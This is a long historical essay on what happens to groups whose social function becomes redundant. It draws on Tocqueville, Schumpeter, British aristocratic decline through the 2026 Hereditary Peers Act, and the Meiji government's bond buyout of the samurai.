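# What history shows about groups whose social function was automated or made redundant

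## What it means for a group to lose its function

Most societies have depended on particular groups for particular services. Knights fought, landlords ran the countryside, scholars staffed the government and weavers made cloth. A group loses its function when a substitute arrives, or a ruler changes the rules, and the people who needed the group find they can manage without it. Writers on aristocracy have long asked whether the group's position then lasts, collapses or gets traded for something, and people who expect AI to make most human work unnecessary have recently taken up the question again.

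### Function, leverage and bargains

A group's social function is the service that others depend on it to provide, such as fighting for a lord or lending to a ruler. A group becomes redundant when others no longer need that service or can get it more cheaply from something else. A king who can hire mercenaries, for example, has less use for knights. Leverage is whatever the group can still withhold, threaten or offer while others are deciding its position. Dockworkers who can leave a full ship in port have leverage, while a weaver working alone in a cottage has very little. A buyout is a payment to a group for giving up a privilege, a claim or its control over work, as when a government gives warriors bonds in place of their hereditary stipends.

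The commitment problem is the difficulty of trusting a promise from someone who will later gain by breaking it. A group tends to strike its bargain while it is strong and depend on it once it is weak. The tax exemption of the French nobility is a fair example. According to Jonathan Dewald's *The Aristocracy and Gentry*, the French Crown claimed a monopoly on direct taxation in 1439 and, in implicit exchange, left the nobles untaxed. In 1695 Louis XIV, desperate for money to pay his armies, introduced the capitation, a direct tax that nobles had to pay like everyone else. They stayed exempt from many other taxes, so the Crown broke only part of the bargain, about 250 years after making it. Other rulers ended noble tax exemptions outright, the duke of Savoy in 1731 and the Habsburgs in 1771. By then no private army could withstand trained royal troops, so nobles were less able to resist. Still,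 the Crown's need for money is enough to explain the tax of 1695 without any theory of bargaining.

A group's function is distinct from its leverage, though the two are easily confused. French nobles argued that they owed no cash because they paid a "tax of blood" on the battlefield. Dewald is unconvinced, and finds that privilege varied more with the strength of governments than with the services of nobles. English kings were strong early, and everyone in England paid taxes, including peers. In Brandenburg-Prussia, the nobles consented to some taxation and in return got a near monopoly on official posts, tax-free grain exports and a monopoly on brewing beer. These look like negotiated terms. A group can bargain with the threat it poses as well as with its usefulness, and it may remain a threat long after it stops being useful.

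### Whose position, and which part of it

"Position" covers at least four things: income, legal privilege, prestige and political power. A secure elite has all four, which makes them look like one thing, but a group can have some without the others. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter gave the example of Jacob Fugger and Agostino Chigi, two of the great bankers of the Renaissance. They were enormously rich, but in Schumpeter's judgment they had very little influence on the policies of Charles V or Pope Leo X, and paid heavily for the privileges they had. Many poor nobles had a title and legal rights but so little money that, as Dewald describes, they lived as dependents and servants of the great.

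Whether the French nobility survived the Revolution depends on whether one counts its privileges and offices or its property and influence. The Revolution ended feudal rents, saleable offices and most formal distinctions of rank. Yet most aristocratic families kept their property, and after 1815 many were prominent again in society and politics.

It also depends on whether "the nobility" means particular families or the class as a whole. Dewald cites an estimate that about 20 per cent of French noble families disappeared in each generation, for reasons that had little to do with losing a function: too few children, too many children who never married, disease, and death in battle. If that rate held steady, only about a third of the original families would remain after five generations (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). New families replaced those that disappeared, so the nobility continued. Schumpeter similarly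 observed that the elements that made up Europe's top stratum around the year 900 had practically disappeared by 1500, though a top stratum existed at both dates.

A class can survive after its original families have left it. Families can also keep their standing after a government abolishes their class in law, with the grandchildren of its members turning up in the universities and ministries. This tendency of a former elite's descendants to remain over-represented in later elites is usually called persistence. Among manual workers, gains and losses can fall on different generations. A payment to the men now working on the docks does not compensate sons who expected to follow them there. A handloom weaver was still ruined even if the grandchildren later earned good wages in a factory. The same event can look like a disaster or a smooth adjustment if an account follows only the people displaced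 or only their descendants.

### Tocqueville: privilege without government

The best-known account of a group that kept its privileges after giving up its work is Alexis de Tocqueville's *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, a translation of the book now usually called *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856). Tocqueville asked why the Revolution, which set out to destroy what was left of medieval institutions, broke out where they were least burdensome, and why French peasants, rather than German ones, hated their lords. In most German states, a peasant who left the estate could be brought back by force, and he needed his lord's consent to marry or change his occupation. In some places he owed three days' labour a week. French peasants had come and gone as they pleased for so long that, except in one or two eastern provinces, nobody remembered when serfdom had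 ended.

Part of Tocqueville's explanation is that the French lords had stopped governing. By the eighteenth century, parish officers assessed the taxes, repaired the church and built the schools. The intendant, the king's administrator in the province, nominated some of these officers, and the peasants elected the rest. The lord neither chose nor supervised them. Intendants told their subordinates to treat him as merely the principal inhabitant of the parish. Manorial courts were the only public authority the nobles kept, and the Crown had restricted these courts so much that the nobles valued them mainly for the income.

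The dues, however, continued. A peasant who bought a field paid the lord a fine on the sale. He had to grind his corn at the lord's mill and crush his grapes in the lord's press. The lord's pigeons ate his crop, as did game that only the lord could hunt, and the lord took a toll at the market. "The political element had disappeared; the pecuniary element alone remained," Tocqueville wrote, and in some instances it had grown. When nobles kept order, judged disputes and helped the weak, people had put up with the dues much as they put up with taxes to a government, but now they owed them to a neighbour who no longer did any of these things.

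Tocqueville gave equal weight to the fact that French peasants owned land, although this part of his explanation is quoted less often. To establish it, he searched out the land-tax returns that parishes had drawn up under a law of 1790. In the few villages where he found them, there had already been half to two-thirds as many landowners as in his own day, although France's population had since grown by more than a quarter. Ownership changed what the dues meant to peasants, because a tenant farmer can deduct the tithe from his rent, whereas an owner bears it himself, on land he has spent all his savings to buy.

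Tocqueville's comparisons do not separate this second cause, peasant landownership, from the lords' loss of function. In England and most of Germany, the landlords governed and few peasants owned land. Along the Rhine, where revolutionary feeling spread fastest, peasants owned land and also lived almost as freely as the French did. No region he compares clearly has idle lords and landless peasants, or governing lords and many peasant owners, so we cannot tell how much of the hatred came from the lords' idleness. An earlier revolt gives some support to the idea that lost function mattered. Dewald notes that the leaders of the Jacquerie, a French peasant revolt of 1358, justified it by the nobles' failure to protect everyone else. This suggests that four centuries before the Revolution, people already saw noble privilege as something granted in return for a service, and objected when the nobles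 failed to provide it.

Historians have also come to doubt that the nobles were so idle. Dewald reports an interpretation in which European nobles in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries exchanged one political role for another, more effective one. Their assemblies met less often, but their share of military and administrative posts grew, and they helped make policy at court. This is evidence against the view that the nobility was purely ornamental, but it is a weaker objection to Tocqueville's argument about the village. A noble with a regiment or a royal office was useful to the king, but the peasants who paid to use his mill did not benefit from that work. A group can therefore keep a function without serving the people who pay for its privileges.

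### Schumpeter: standing follows function, slowly

While Tocqueville was explaining hatred, Schumpeter wanted to explain rank. His fullest account is a 1927 essay on social classes, available in English in *Imperialism and Social Classes* and in French in *Impérialisme et classes sociales* (1972). He argued that every class has a function, and that its rank depends on how much importance society gives that function and how well the class performs it. In his view, the relative rank of classes changes only when one of these factors does.

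His example is the European nobility. In the early Middle Ages war was a normal condition of life, and anyone who could not fight needed a protector who could. Once horses wore armour, fighting became a technical skill that took daily practice, and men who did not specialise dropped out of it. The warriors performed well and their standing rose. They took on other work that suited people used to giving orders, and they conquered land. From the late Middle Ages fighting gradually changed from a way of life to an occasional duty, which nobles came to regard as a chore. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries princes could get money from their assemblies by reminding the nobles that they owed service in person, and they spent part of that money on mercenaries. Once the mercenary system worked, calling up the nobility made no military sense.

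Schumpeter thought new weapons played only a small part in the nobles' loss of their military function. He argued that the nobles could have taken up the musket and the cannon, just as they had once mastered fighting on horseback. In his account, mercenary armies appeared because the nobles were failing to turn out for war, and these armies then made the loss permanent. This claim is important for a theory of redundancy because it contradicts the familiar story that gunpowder made knights obsolete.

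The lag occurs because law and custom change last. The nobility's legal position improved through the fifteenth, sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, even as it lost its independence to the state, and began to worsen systematically only in the eighteenth. Nobles had never looked more splendid than at the court of the eighteenth-century kings. Schumpeter thought the lavish royal spending on them was meant to turn independent landowners into obedient courtiers, more by money than by force, which amounts to an informal buyout. A class in this situation can give way in good time and by legal means, or it can wait for a revolution to remove it. He thought the outcome was the same either way and the difference was mainly speed, as the English and French nobilities showed.

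He added a major condition, that a class that loses its function falls only if its members cannot take up another of equal importance. Members of an old ruling class have an advantage in looking for one because they keep their prestige and connections for a while after their original work ends. The nobility turned to state office and managing its estates, which slowed its decline but did not stop it.

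*Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* gives a reason to expect the lag to end. Schumpeter argued that people who learn to calculate costs and results in business carry the habit into the rest of life and begin to ask why there should be kings, tithes or property. Inherited rights then lose the aura that had kept people from asking what they are for. He thought the leading class of his own century was losing its function too, because capitalist development was undermining the entrepreneur's role as an innovator.

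A serious weakness of the theory is that Schumpeter did not say how long the lag could last. He dated the start of the nobility's decline to the late Middle Ages, and Dewald finds it plausible that aristocratic society in Europe ended in 1918. A lag of some five centuries is compatible with almost any evidence, because any surviving privilege can be explained as one that has not disappeared yet. Schumpeter himself said the nobility illustrated his theory but did not prove it. In *The Imperious Austrian*, George Catephores quotes Schumpeter's 1919 study of imperialism, where Schumpeter observed that the European middle class took part of the sovereign's power and submitted to him for the rest, rather than supplanting him. This is awkward for the theory, because the middle class's economic function was growing, yet for a long time its political standing did not match. Catephores also mentions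 that signs of a fading aristocracy troubled Schumpeter in later life, which may have influenced how he wrote about its charms.

The condition about new functions is easier to check than the lag. It implies that if two groups lose their work at the same time and only one finds a new function that others need, they should fare differently. But neither Schumpeter's theory nor Tocqueville's easily accounts for a group that has no function and is still paid to give up its position without resistance. Comparing several groups would show how often such payments matter.

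### The eight cases

Comparing these eight groups is useful because they differ in wealth, organization, how quickly they lost their function, and what happened to them afterward. They range from dukes to sharecroppers. Some had a union or a seat in the legislature, while others were scattered across cottages and farms. A single imperial decree ended the Chinese examinations, whereas Britain's landed families lost their political power over several generations. Some groups got money or legal protection, and others got nothing.

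| Group | What others needed it for | What made it redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's landed aristocracy | Governing the country and the counties | A wider electorate, salaried officials, cheap foreign grain |
| Japan's samurai | Fighting and administration | A conscript army and a central government |
| China's examination scholars | Staffing the imperial bureaucracy | A decree ending the examinations, and new schools with a new curriculum |
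| German master craftsmen | Making goods and training apprentices under guild rules | Laws opening the trades, then factory competition |
| Britain's handloom weavers | Weaving cloth | The power loom |
| Dockworkers | Loading and unloading loose cargo | The shipping container |
| Southern sharecroppers in the United States | Growing and picking cotton | The mechanical cotton picker |
| Gulf merchants | Supplying rulers with revenue and loans | Oil income |

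New equipment was the main cause for the weavers, the dockworkers and the sharecroppers. In the other five cases, the main cause was law, new learning or new revenue. Technology played a part in some of these too, since factories put pressure on the German craftsmen and better transport helped Russian and American grain compete with European landowners' crops. But the samurai and the Chinese scholars lost their places because their governments decided they wanted a different kind of soldier or official.

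The cases are deliberately mixed because what a group could withhold or threaten after it became redundant may have mattered more than what made it redundant, and cases drawn only from factories and farms could not show that. But the selection favors well-documented groups, most of which fought, petitioned or negotiated. People who lost their function and moved quietly into other work leave much less for historians to find. These eight cases can therefore show how a group kept or lost its position, but not how likely either outcome was.

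## How Britain's landed aristocracy lost power and kept much of its wealth

Around 1850 a few thousand landed families did much of Britain's governing. Peers, who held hereditary titles such as duke or earl, sat in the House of Lords and could block any bill. Their relatives and the gentry, who were landowners without such titles, dominated the House of Commons. Landowners ran the counties as unpaid magistrates, trying minor crimes, setting local taxes and overseeing roads and bridges. They also served as army officers and got their younger sons positions in the Church and government departments. Unlike the French lords Tocqueville described, they governed the people who paid them rent.

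The best-known history of what happened next is David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). According to Noel Annan's review of it in The New York Review of Books, some 7,500 families owned 56 per cent of England and 93 per cent of Scotland in the 1870s, and the nobility and gentry supplied 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons in 1880, about 60 per cent. Between the world wars they supplied barely a tenth. Nobody seriously disputes this political loss, but historians disagree about what happened to the money, and economists disagree about why anyone had relied on aristocrats in the first place.

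### Why governments trusted aristocrats

*A theory of the pre-modern British aristocracy* (2009), by the economist Douglas Allen, argues that aristocrats provided the service of a "trustworthy servant" from about 1550 to 1880, and that habits which seem wasteful made them employable. They built remote country houses, turned good farmland into parks and tied up their estates so that the heir could not sell them. In this account, giving public offices to landowners' sons was more than plain nepotism.

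They could do so because hardly anyone could measure an official's work. If a naval captain missed a battle, the Admiralty could not tell whether the wind had kept him away or he had avoided it. Low tax receipts might mean a bad harvest or a dishonest collector. The Crown and its ministers therefore gave posts to people with a great deal to lose. Allen calls what they stood to lose "hostage capital", meaning assets that are valuable to someone whom other aristocrats accept and worth little to anyone else. Examples include a country seat that the family could not sell or farm profitably, and an education in Latin, dancing and good manners. An official who lost his patron's trust lost his future posts and his place in society, and he could not use what he had invested to start again in trade.

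Koyama (2012), reviewing Allen's book *The Institutional Revolution*, explains that the same reasoning kept the middle classes out, because they had too little at stake. A rich merchant could still get in, but according to *Aristocracy and Hostage Capital*, Panickssery's summary of Allen's paper, he had to marry outside the merchant class, build a country seat and keep his children away from business.

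A reader of Panickssery's summary asked how a bigger punishment helps if nobody can tell whether an official is doing the job well. Langlois (2013), in a review essay on *The Institutional Revolution*, suggests as a partial answer that patrons judged loyalty over a long pattern of conduct. One missed battle proved nothing, but a captain who repeatedly reported contrary winds could lose his patron even though no court could convict him.

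The army relied less on trust. An officer bought his commission, could usually resell it, and earned part of his return from plunder. Allen argues that this system attracted men who expected to be good at fighting and gave them a reason to pursue the enemy. Koyama found this part of the book convincing.

According to a review from the Independent Institute, Allen thought that aristocratic investments lost their value once measurement "could substitute for trust". Better clocks, better communications and standardized goods made it easier to supervise salaried strangers. Business also became more profitable, so families gave up more by putting their fortunes into parkland.

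The theory is ingenious, but the evidence for it is thin. Deirdre McCloskey made this criticism in the title of her 2013 response, *A Neo-Institutionalism of Measurement, Without Measurement*. Koyama finds the book's hypotheses intriguing but thinks Allen did not test them enough against rival explanations. Langlois offers one, the growth of markets and the state. The civil service grew from about 16,000 employees in 1760 to 167,628 in 1914, far more than patrons could vouch for personally. If Langlois is right, the state would have outgrown the aristocrats' method even if monitoring officials had not become easier.

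Allen also calls the aristocrats' retreat from power voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the events of 1871 and 1909–11, when the House of Lords resisted until the government found a way around it.

### The losses, from the civil service to the veto

The civil service changed slowly. The Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1853 recommended admitting candidates only by competitive examination, and the Indian civil service adopted the idea. In Britain, patrons could still nominate people to some posts after Queen Victoria's death in 1901. In Annan's account, middle-class professional ideals prevailed only in the twentieth century, first at the Colonial Office, then at the Home Office in 1908 and finally at the Treasury in 1911.

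Army officers also lost a privilege, but they were compensated for it. In 1871 Gladstone's government introduced a bill to end the purchase of commissions and pay officers what theirs were worth, including the illegal premium that many had paid above the official price. When the Lords held the bill up, Gladstone had the Queen abolish purchase by royal warrant, which needed no vote in Parliament. The compensation still depended on the bill, so the peers passed it, though they also censured the government. The Treasury paid out several million pounds. Officers had a strong claim because they had bought their commissions and the state had allowed them to resell them, whereas a landowner who was used to getting his nephew a clerkship had nothing comparable to sell.

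Voting reform weakened the landowners' hold on the Commons. The Reform Acts of 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to many working men, first in the towns and then in the countryside, and after the secret ballot was introduced in 1872, landlords could no longer check how their tenants voted. In 1888 Parliament transferred most of the magistrates' administrative work in England and Wales to elected county councils. Landowners won many of the first council seats, but they now had to stand for election.

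The fall in farm prices hurt landowners differently, by reducing their income without making their governing any less useful. In the late 1870s North American railways reached the prairies, and cheap wheat arrived in Britain just as farmers were suffering bad harvests and cattle disease. Annan, following Cannadine, treats the collapse in land values as the event that destroyed the aristocracy's power, with only the owners of urban estates, such as the Dukes of Westminster and Bedford, relatively unharmed. Death duties followed. The estate duty of 1894 had a top rate of 8 per cent, which applied only to estates above £1 million, but by the middle of the twentieth century the top rate was 80 per cent. Families could avoid some of the tax by handing over the estate before the owner died or by putting it into a private company, though Annan says they were slow to learn how.

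The peers' remaining leverage was their veto over legislation, which they lost because they used it against the Liberal government elected in 1906. The Lords blocked much of the government's programme, and in 1909 they rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes to pay for pensions and warships. The Parliament Act 1911 took away their power to stop money bills and let them delay most other bills for only about two years. The Lords themselves passed the act after the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, revealed that the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them.

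Annan thinks the peers gave up power with little resistance mainly because they could still belong to the House of Lords, which he calls an agreeable club. Their seats would then have been a kind of informal compensation, in the form of prestige. This may well have made the loss easier to accept, but the threat of several hundred new Liberal peers is enough to explain the 1911 vote.

### Ireland: the landlords who sold to their tenants

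Irish landlords lost their land, and the British state paid them to give it up. During the Land War of 1879–82, many tenants withheld rent and boycotted landlords and their agents. Parliament responded in 1881 by letting courts fix rents. Irish estates were now poor investments because the tenants were hostile and the owners did not control their own income.

From 1885 the government lent Irish tenants the full price of their farms. Under the Wyndham Act of 1903, the Treasury encouraged landlords to sell by paying them in cash and adding a 12 per cent bonus. The Act gave tenants 68½ years to repay their loans, in instalments that were usually lower than their old rent. By 1921 tenants had bought, or were buying, more than half of Ireland's farmland.

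Irish landlords who sold under the 1903 Act received a bonus on top of the price, so Annan's claim that the aristocrats "were expropriated in Ireland" does not fit them. Even when the new Irish Free State forced the remaining landlords to sell in 1923, it gave them bonds in return. Some aristocrats did lose their houses to arson in the fighting of the early 1920s.

These terms were generous for landlords whose tenants wanted them gone. British governments wanted peace in the Irish countryside and were prepared to pay for it, and the landlords had friends in the House of Lords, which could still veto a harsher bill. The Wyndham Act passed eight years before the Lords lost that power, and the timing probably helped the landlords. Landowners in England, who faced the same fall in grain prices but no comparable revolt, got no such scheme and had to find their own buyers.

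### What happened to the money

Cannadine traces the decline of aristocratic wealth from the farming crisis of the late 1870s. According to Annan's summary, Cannadine concludes that a few aristocrats still have reduced but intact fortunes, though the landowning aristocracy no longer exists as a class.

*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) tested this against more systematic evidence: probate records, which give the value of a person's estate at death. Bond and Morton collected every available record for hereditary peers in England and Wales over those 160 years. They adjusted the values for prices, to see whether peers became poorer in absolute terms, and for wealth per head, to see whether they fell behind as the country grew richer.

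Peers' average wealth did not fall on either measure during the agricultural depression. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. The value of peers' estates recovered from the 1980s, reaching Victorian levels after inflation but not relative to the country's wealth. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers put the average at more than £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. Even at the low point, the average peer was in the richest 1 per cent. Most had become or remained rentiers, people who can live off what they own without working.

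This is closer to Cannadine's account than it looks. Cannadine wrote about the gentry as well as the peers, and a squire with 2,000 acres of wheat had far less to fall back on than a duke who owned streets in London. Governments were also giving titles to businessmen who were much richer than the older landed families, which held up the peers' average wealth. Bond and Morton found that these newcomers masked a decline between the wars.

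Probate records are also poor evidence of a fall in the value of land. Before the 1890s they left out land altogether. Many great estates were under family settlements, which gave the current holder the income but not the right to dispose of the property, and Bond and Morton excluded settled wealth throughout to keep the series consistent. They argue that this makes their case for persistence harder to prove, since peers were richer than the figures show. That holds for the level of wealth but not for the timing of losses, because a settled estate could lose half its value in the 1880s without the loss appearing directly in the owner's probate. Probate also records wealth at death, so the records of the 1940s reflect losses from earlier decades.

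The opposite problem arises later, because rich families moved more of their property into trusts as death duties rose, and trusts do not appear in probate. Bond and Morton cite an estimate by the economist Neil Cummins that concealment of this kind accounts for 20 to 32 per cent of the measured decline in the wealth of the richest Britons up to 1992. Some of the apparent post-war collapse in peers' fortunes therefore probably reflects wealth they no longer declared.

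The study makes it very hard to believe that the peerage as a whole ended up poor, though it does not show that landowners got through the farming crisis unharmed. It also casts doubt on the idea that aristocrats lost money because they were aristocrats. New business peerages started out richer than old landed ones, but their wealth fell further and the gap disappeared over time. Bond and Morton attribute the decline to war and taxation, which hit the rich in general.

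Landowners had more capital and education than almost anyone, yet they did not lead the Industrial Revolution. Doepke and Zilibotti (2005), in *Social class and the spirit of capitalism*, attribute this to the preferences that parents pass on to their children. In their model, parents can teach a child patience or a taste for leisure, and they choose according to the life they expect the child to lead. A craftsman or merchant earns little while learning the trade and much more later, so he benefits from patience. A landowner collects rent whether he works or not, so he benefits more from a taste for leisure. When industry began to reward saving and patience, middle-class families had been teaching those habits for generations.

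Allen's theory also predicts a distaste for trade, but for a different reason: a family that could easily make its living in business would have less to lose by cheating the Crown. Once office no longer depends on hostage capital, Allen's theory predicts that aristocrats will take up business readily, whereas Doepke and Zilibotti's predicts that they will struggle at it. The evidence is mixed. More than forty peers were company directors by 1920, but Annan says that promoters wanted most of them for their respectable names. The heirs of the business peers ended up no richer than the old landed families, which is consistent with the children of the rich learning to live on their rents, though heavy taxes would produce the same pattern.

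### The last hereditary seats

The 1911 Act let peers keep their seats in the House of Lords. Labour won the 1997 election promising to remove all the hereditary peers, who numbered about 750. *The Weatherill Amendment* (Brocklehurst, 2007), a history for the House of Lords Library, describes how 92 of them kept their seats.

The peers could not win, because the government could use the Parliament Act to override them, but they could waste a great deal of its time. Some leading Conservatives wanted to do that. Viscount Cranborne, who led the party in the Lords, preferred to bargain. "Our resistance may be heroic but we would lose," he later told the House. He negotiated in secret with ministers and settled terms with Tony Blair in November 1998, without his party's approval. William Hague, the Conservative leader, exposed the deal in the Commons and sacked Cranborne, then accepted the deal's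 main terms.

Under the deal, one in ten hereditary peers, 75 in all, would stay, elected by their colleagues. The negotiators added 15 places for deputy speakers and two for the holders of ceremonial offices, bringing the total to 92. In return, the Lords would not obstruct the government's other legislation. Lord Irvine, the Lord Chancellor, called the compromise "binding in honour" and said the 92 would leave only after a second stage of reform. Cranborne hoped that their presence would irritate Labour into completing the reform. The political scientist Donald Shell, whom Brocklehurst quotes, suspected that it would have the opposite effect, since the leaders of both main parties would find the interim House comfortable enough.

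Shell was right. The second stage never came, and the temporary arrangement lasted more than 26 years. When one of the 92 died or retired, another hereditary peer won the seat in a by-election. In Westminster Brief's record of the final debate on the *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2026), a Labour peer recalled a 2016 by-election with seven candidates and three voters.

Labour returned to power in 2024 and introduced a bill to remove the remaining hereditary peers. Lord Howard, a former Conservative leader, objected that the 1999 agreement guaranteed their place until stage two of Lords reform, according to Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill Debate* (2025). This is a clear example of the commitment problem. The ministers who made the promise had left office, no court would enforce it, and the peers had already kept their side by letting the 1999 Act pass.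 The Lords voted to let the sitting hereditary peers stay, but the Commons overturned the vote by a majority of 259.

The hereditary peers got a smaller deal. The government offered some life peerages, which carry a seat but do not pass to an heir, to the Conservatives and the crossbenchers, who belong to no party. The House of Lords Library quotes the government's leader in the Lords accepting the Conservatives' argument that their party relied on the experience of hereditary peers, especially on the front bench. The Conservative leader in the Lords then advised his side not to force another vote. In 1999 the peers' main leverage had been the trouble they could cause, but this time their usefulness to their parties counted for more.

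The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* (2026) became law on 18 March 2026. It ended the hereditary right to sit in the Lords when the parliamentary session closed on 29 April. When the bill completed its passage on 10 March, 85 hereditary peers still had seats. Three of them had received life peerages the previous December, and the government's list of *Political Peerages May 2026* (2026) named 26 more: 15 Conservatives, nine crossbenchers and two Labour peers. About a third of the group, including the Duke of Wellington, kept a place in Parliament this way, but their heirs will inherit only the hereditary titles.

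## How Japan's government bought out the samurai

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors. They were also its officials under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Most served one of the 250 to 300 lords, or daimyo, who ran their own domains under the shogun. *The Last or Lasting Samurai?* (Ichimura, Sawada and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict division of work in which samurai could not go into business and commoners could not hold public office. Samurai families received a hereditary stipend for their service, usually measured in rice.

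By the middle of the nineteenth century, Japan had been at peace for more than two hundred years and had far more samurai than jobs for them. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, quotes an American teacher who complained in 1871 of "an excess of officials and lazy rice-eaters who do not work". Paying off the samurai was bound to be expensive because there were so many of them. Harootunian (1960), in *The Economic Rehabilitation of the Samurai in the Early Meiji Period*, puts their number at about 1.8 million people in 400,000 families, roughly 5 per cent of the population. Britain's landed class, by comparison, was a few thousand families.

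The people who ended samurai privilege were mostly samurai themselves. In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, men from a few domains in the south and west, chiefly Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name. Yamada describes their leaders as lower-ranking samurai from domains that had already reformed their own economies and armies. These leaders stood to lose only small stipends, and they now had a national government to run. In 1871 they abolished the domains, which made the central government responsible for samurai stipends. These payments made up between a quarter and a third of its spending in the 1870s. In 1873 they introduced conscription, which allowed farmers' sons with rifles to do the fighting.

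The samurai's other function, staffing the government, survived, although they no longer had an exclusive right to it. The new state needed officials, teachers and police officers, and most of the people with the education for such work were samurai.

### The terms of the buyout

Finance officials were planning a buyout before the central government took over the samurai's stipends from the domains. According to Senda (1984), in *On the Seven Per Cent Sterling Foreign Loan floated in 1873*, most of them already favoured exchanging stipends for bonds while the domains still existed, and they planned to pay for this with a foreign loan.

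From 1873 samurai could exchange their stipends for cash and bonds. Basco and Tang report in *The Samurai Bond* that about a third of those eligible did so, for 36 million yen. In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and converted all the remaining stipends into bonds worth 174 million yen, with no cash. The two rounds totaled 210 million yen, nearly half of Japan's national income for 1876.

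The state's annual payments fell from 34.6 million yen before the Restoration to 12.8 million after the compulsory conversion, a cut of 63 per cent. The bonds account for only part of that saving, because the domains and the new government had already reduced many stipends.

In 1876 the government converted samurai stipends into bonds on a sliding scale that favoured smaller stipends. It multiplied a samurai's annual stipend by a number of years to set the value of his bonds, which usually paid 5, 6 or 7 per cent interest. A lord with 100,000 yen a year got five years' worth, or 500,000 yen of bonds, which at 5 per cent paid 25,000 yen a year, a quarter of his old stipend. A foot soldier with 20 yen a year got 14 years' worth, or 280 yen of bonds, which at 7 per cent paid 19.60 yen a year, 98 per cent of his old stipend.

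| Annual stipend (yen) | Value of bonds, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Share of income kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 or more | 5 | 5% | 25% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 6.5 | 5% | 32.5% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 7.5 | 5% | 37.5% |
| 250 to 300 | 10 | 6% | 60% |
| 100 to 150 | 11 | 6% | 66% |
| 75 to 100 | 11.5 | 7% | 80.5% |
| Below 25 | 14 | 7% | 98% |

Applied strictly, the scale would have left a man who had received 100 yen a year with 66 yen, and a man who had received 99 with about 80, so officials adjusted the payments near each threshold. These terms applied only to hereditary stipends. Samurai whose stipends ended at death got bonds worth half as many years of stipend, so even the poorest of them kept only 49 per cent of their income.

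Even former samurai who kept 98 per cent of their stipends were not comfortable. Harootunian's notes record 113 million yen in bonds for about 311,000 former samurai, an average of 363 yen each. At 7 per cent interest, the average holding paid about 25 yen a year. National income was roughly 12 yen per head, so a family of four or five living on that interest had about half the average income per person.

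The price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880. Stipends paid in rice had kept their value when food prices rose, but the government had switched stipends to fixed sums of money in 1875, and the bonds also paid a fixed number of yen. For a family that spent most of its money on food, interest worth 98 per cent of the old stipend now bought about what 49 per cent had bought before. By the same measure, the greatest lords' interest fell from 25 per cent of their old stipends to about 12 per cent. Deflation between 1881 and 1886 restored much of the bonds' purchasing power, but this did not help anyone who had already sold them.

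The government repaid the bonds in full, finishing the 7 per cent issue in 1891 and the 5 per cent issue in 1906. The case therefore fits the commitment problem poorly, since the state kept its promise and many samurai still got much less than they had reason to expect. Basco and Tang suggest that inflation may also have made samurai doubt that the government would pay, and so rush to invest their bonds in businesses.

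### Revolt, then petitions

Samurai in several western towns revolted in the autumn of 1876, within months of the conversion and a ban on carrying swords. The largest revolt, the Satsuma Rebellion, began early in 1877. Its leader, Saigō Takamori, had helped overthrow the shogun and served in the new government until 1873. By September the conscript army had destroyed his forces, and the samurai never rebelled on that scale again.

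The government had given Satsuma's samurai better terms than almost anyone else. A small part of the 1876 bond issue, worth 9.2 million yen, paid 10 per cent, and Basco and Tang's totals by prefecture imply that about nine-tenths of it went to Kagoshima, the heart of the old Satsuma domain. These were the most generous bonds in the country, but they did not prevent its most dangerous revolt. The rebels were also angry about losing their swords, their rank and their say in government, which the bonds did not replace.

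The rebellion also helped to destroy the value of the bonds. The government paid for the war largely by printing money, while new banks that used samurai bonds as capital were issuing notes of their own. The resulting inflation raised the price of rice and reduced what bond income could buy, even for samurai who had not joined Saigō's revolt.

Yamada attributes the opposition's failure to what he calls elite redeployment. The government stripped all samurai of their privileges, then found places in administration, schools, banking and commerce for those with money or skills. These were the people best able to lead a counter-revolution, and without them the samurai who lost out were numerous but weak. The government kept the army out of this arrangement. Yamada contrasts the policy with buying elites off, which leaves them idle and ties up the budget.

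The contrast seems overdrawn. Bonds worth nearly half of national income were a very large payment for giving something up, and they went to unskilled samurai as well as able ones. Saigō's followers had a capable leader and lost because the government had built a better army. Redeployment more convincingly explains why the revolts stayed regional, since thousands of educated samurai elsewhere would have lost their salaries by joining.

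After 1877 samurai opposition moved into politics. Itagaki Taisuke, who had left the government in the same dispute as Saigō, had been calling for an elected assembly since 1874. Harootunian agrees with the Japanese historians who hold that the founders of this movement meant samurai rights when they spoke of "people's rights." One of those historians saw little difference between Itagaki's liberal language and Saigō's rebellion. But by about 1880 prosperous farmers, who paid much of the land tax, had joined in large numbers, so samurai grievances cannot explain the whole movement.

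In 1881 the government promised a parliament, which opened in 1890. *Mobility and Continuity of Political Elites over Phases of Regime Change* (Matsumoto and Okazaki, 2017) presents the promise as a concession to public frustration. Only large taxpayers, about 1 per cent of the population, could vote. This excluded most former samurai, though men of samurai status won about a third of the seats in the first lower house. The old lords, who had lost the largest share of their income, did better. They received noble titles in 1884 and places in the House of Peers in 1890, which gave them a hereditary claim to a part in the new state.

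### Banks, shops and reclaimed land

The government wanted the bonds to become capital, so in 1876 it allowed national banks, which were private banks with a government charter, to use the bonds as founding funds. The number of these banks grew from six that year to 153 in 1879. Samurai, including the former lords, supplied 76 per cent of the banks' capital in 1879, while merchants supplied less than 15 per cent.

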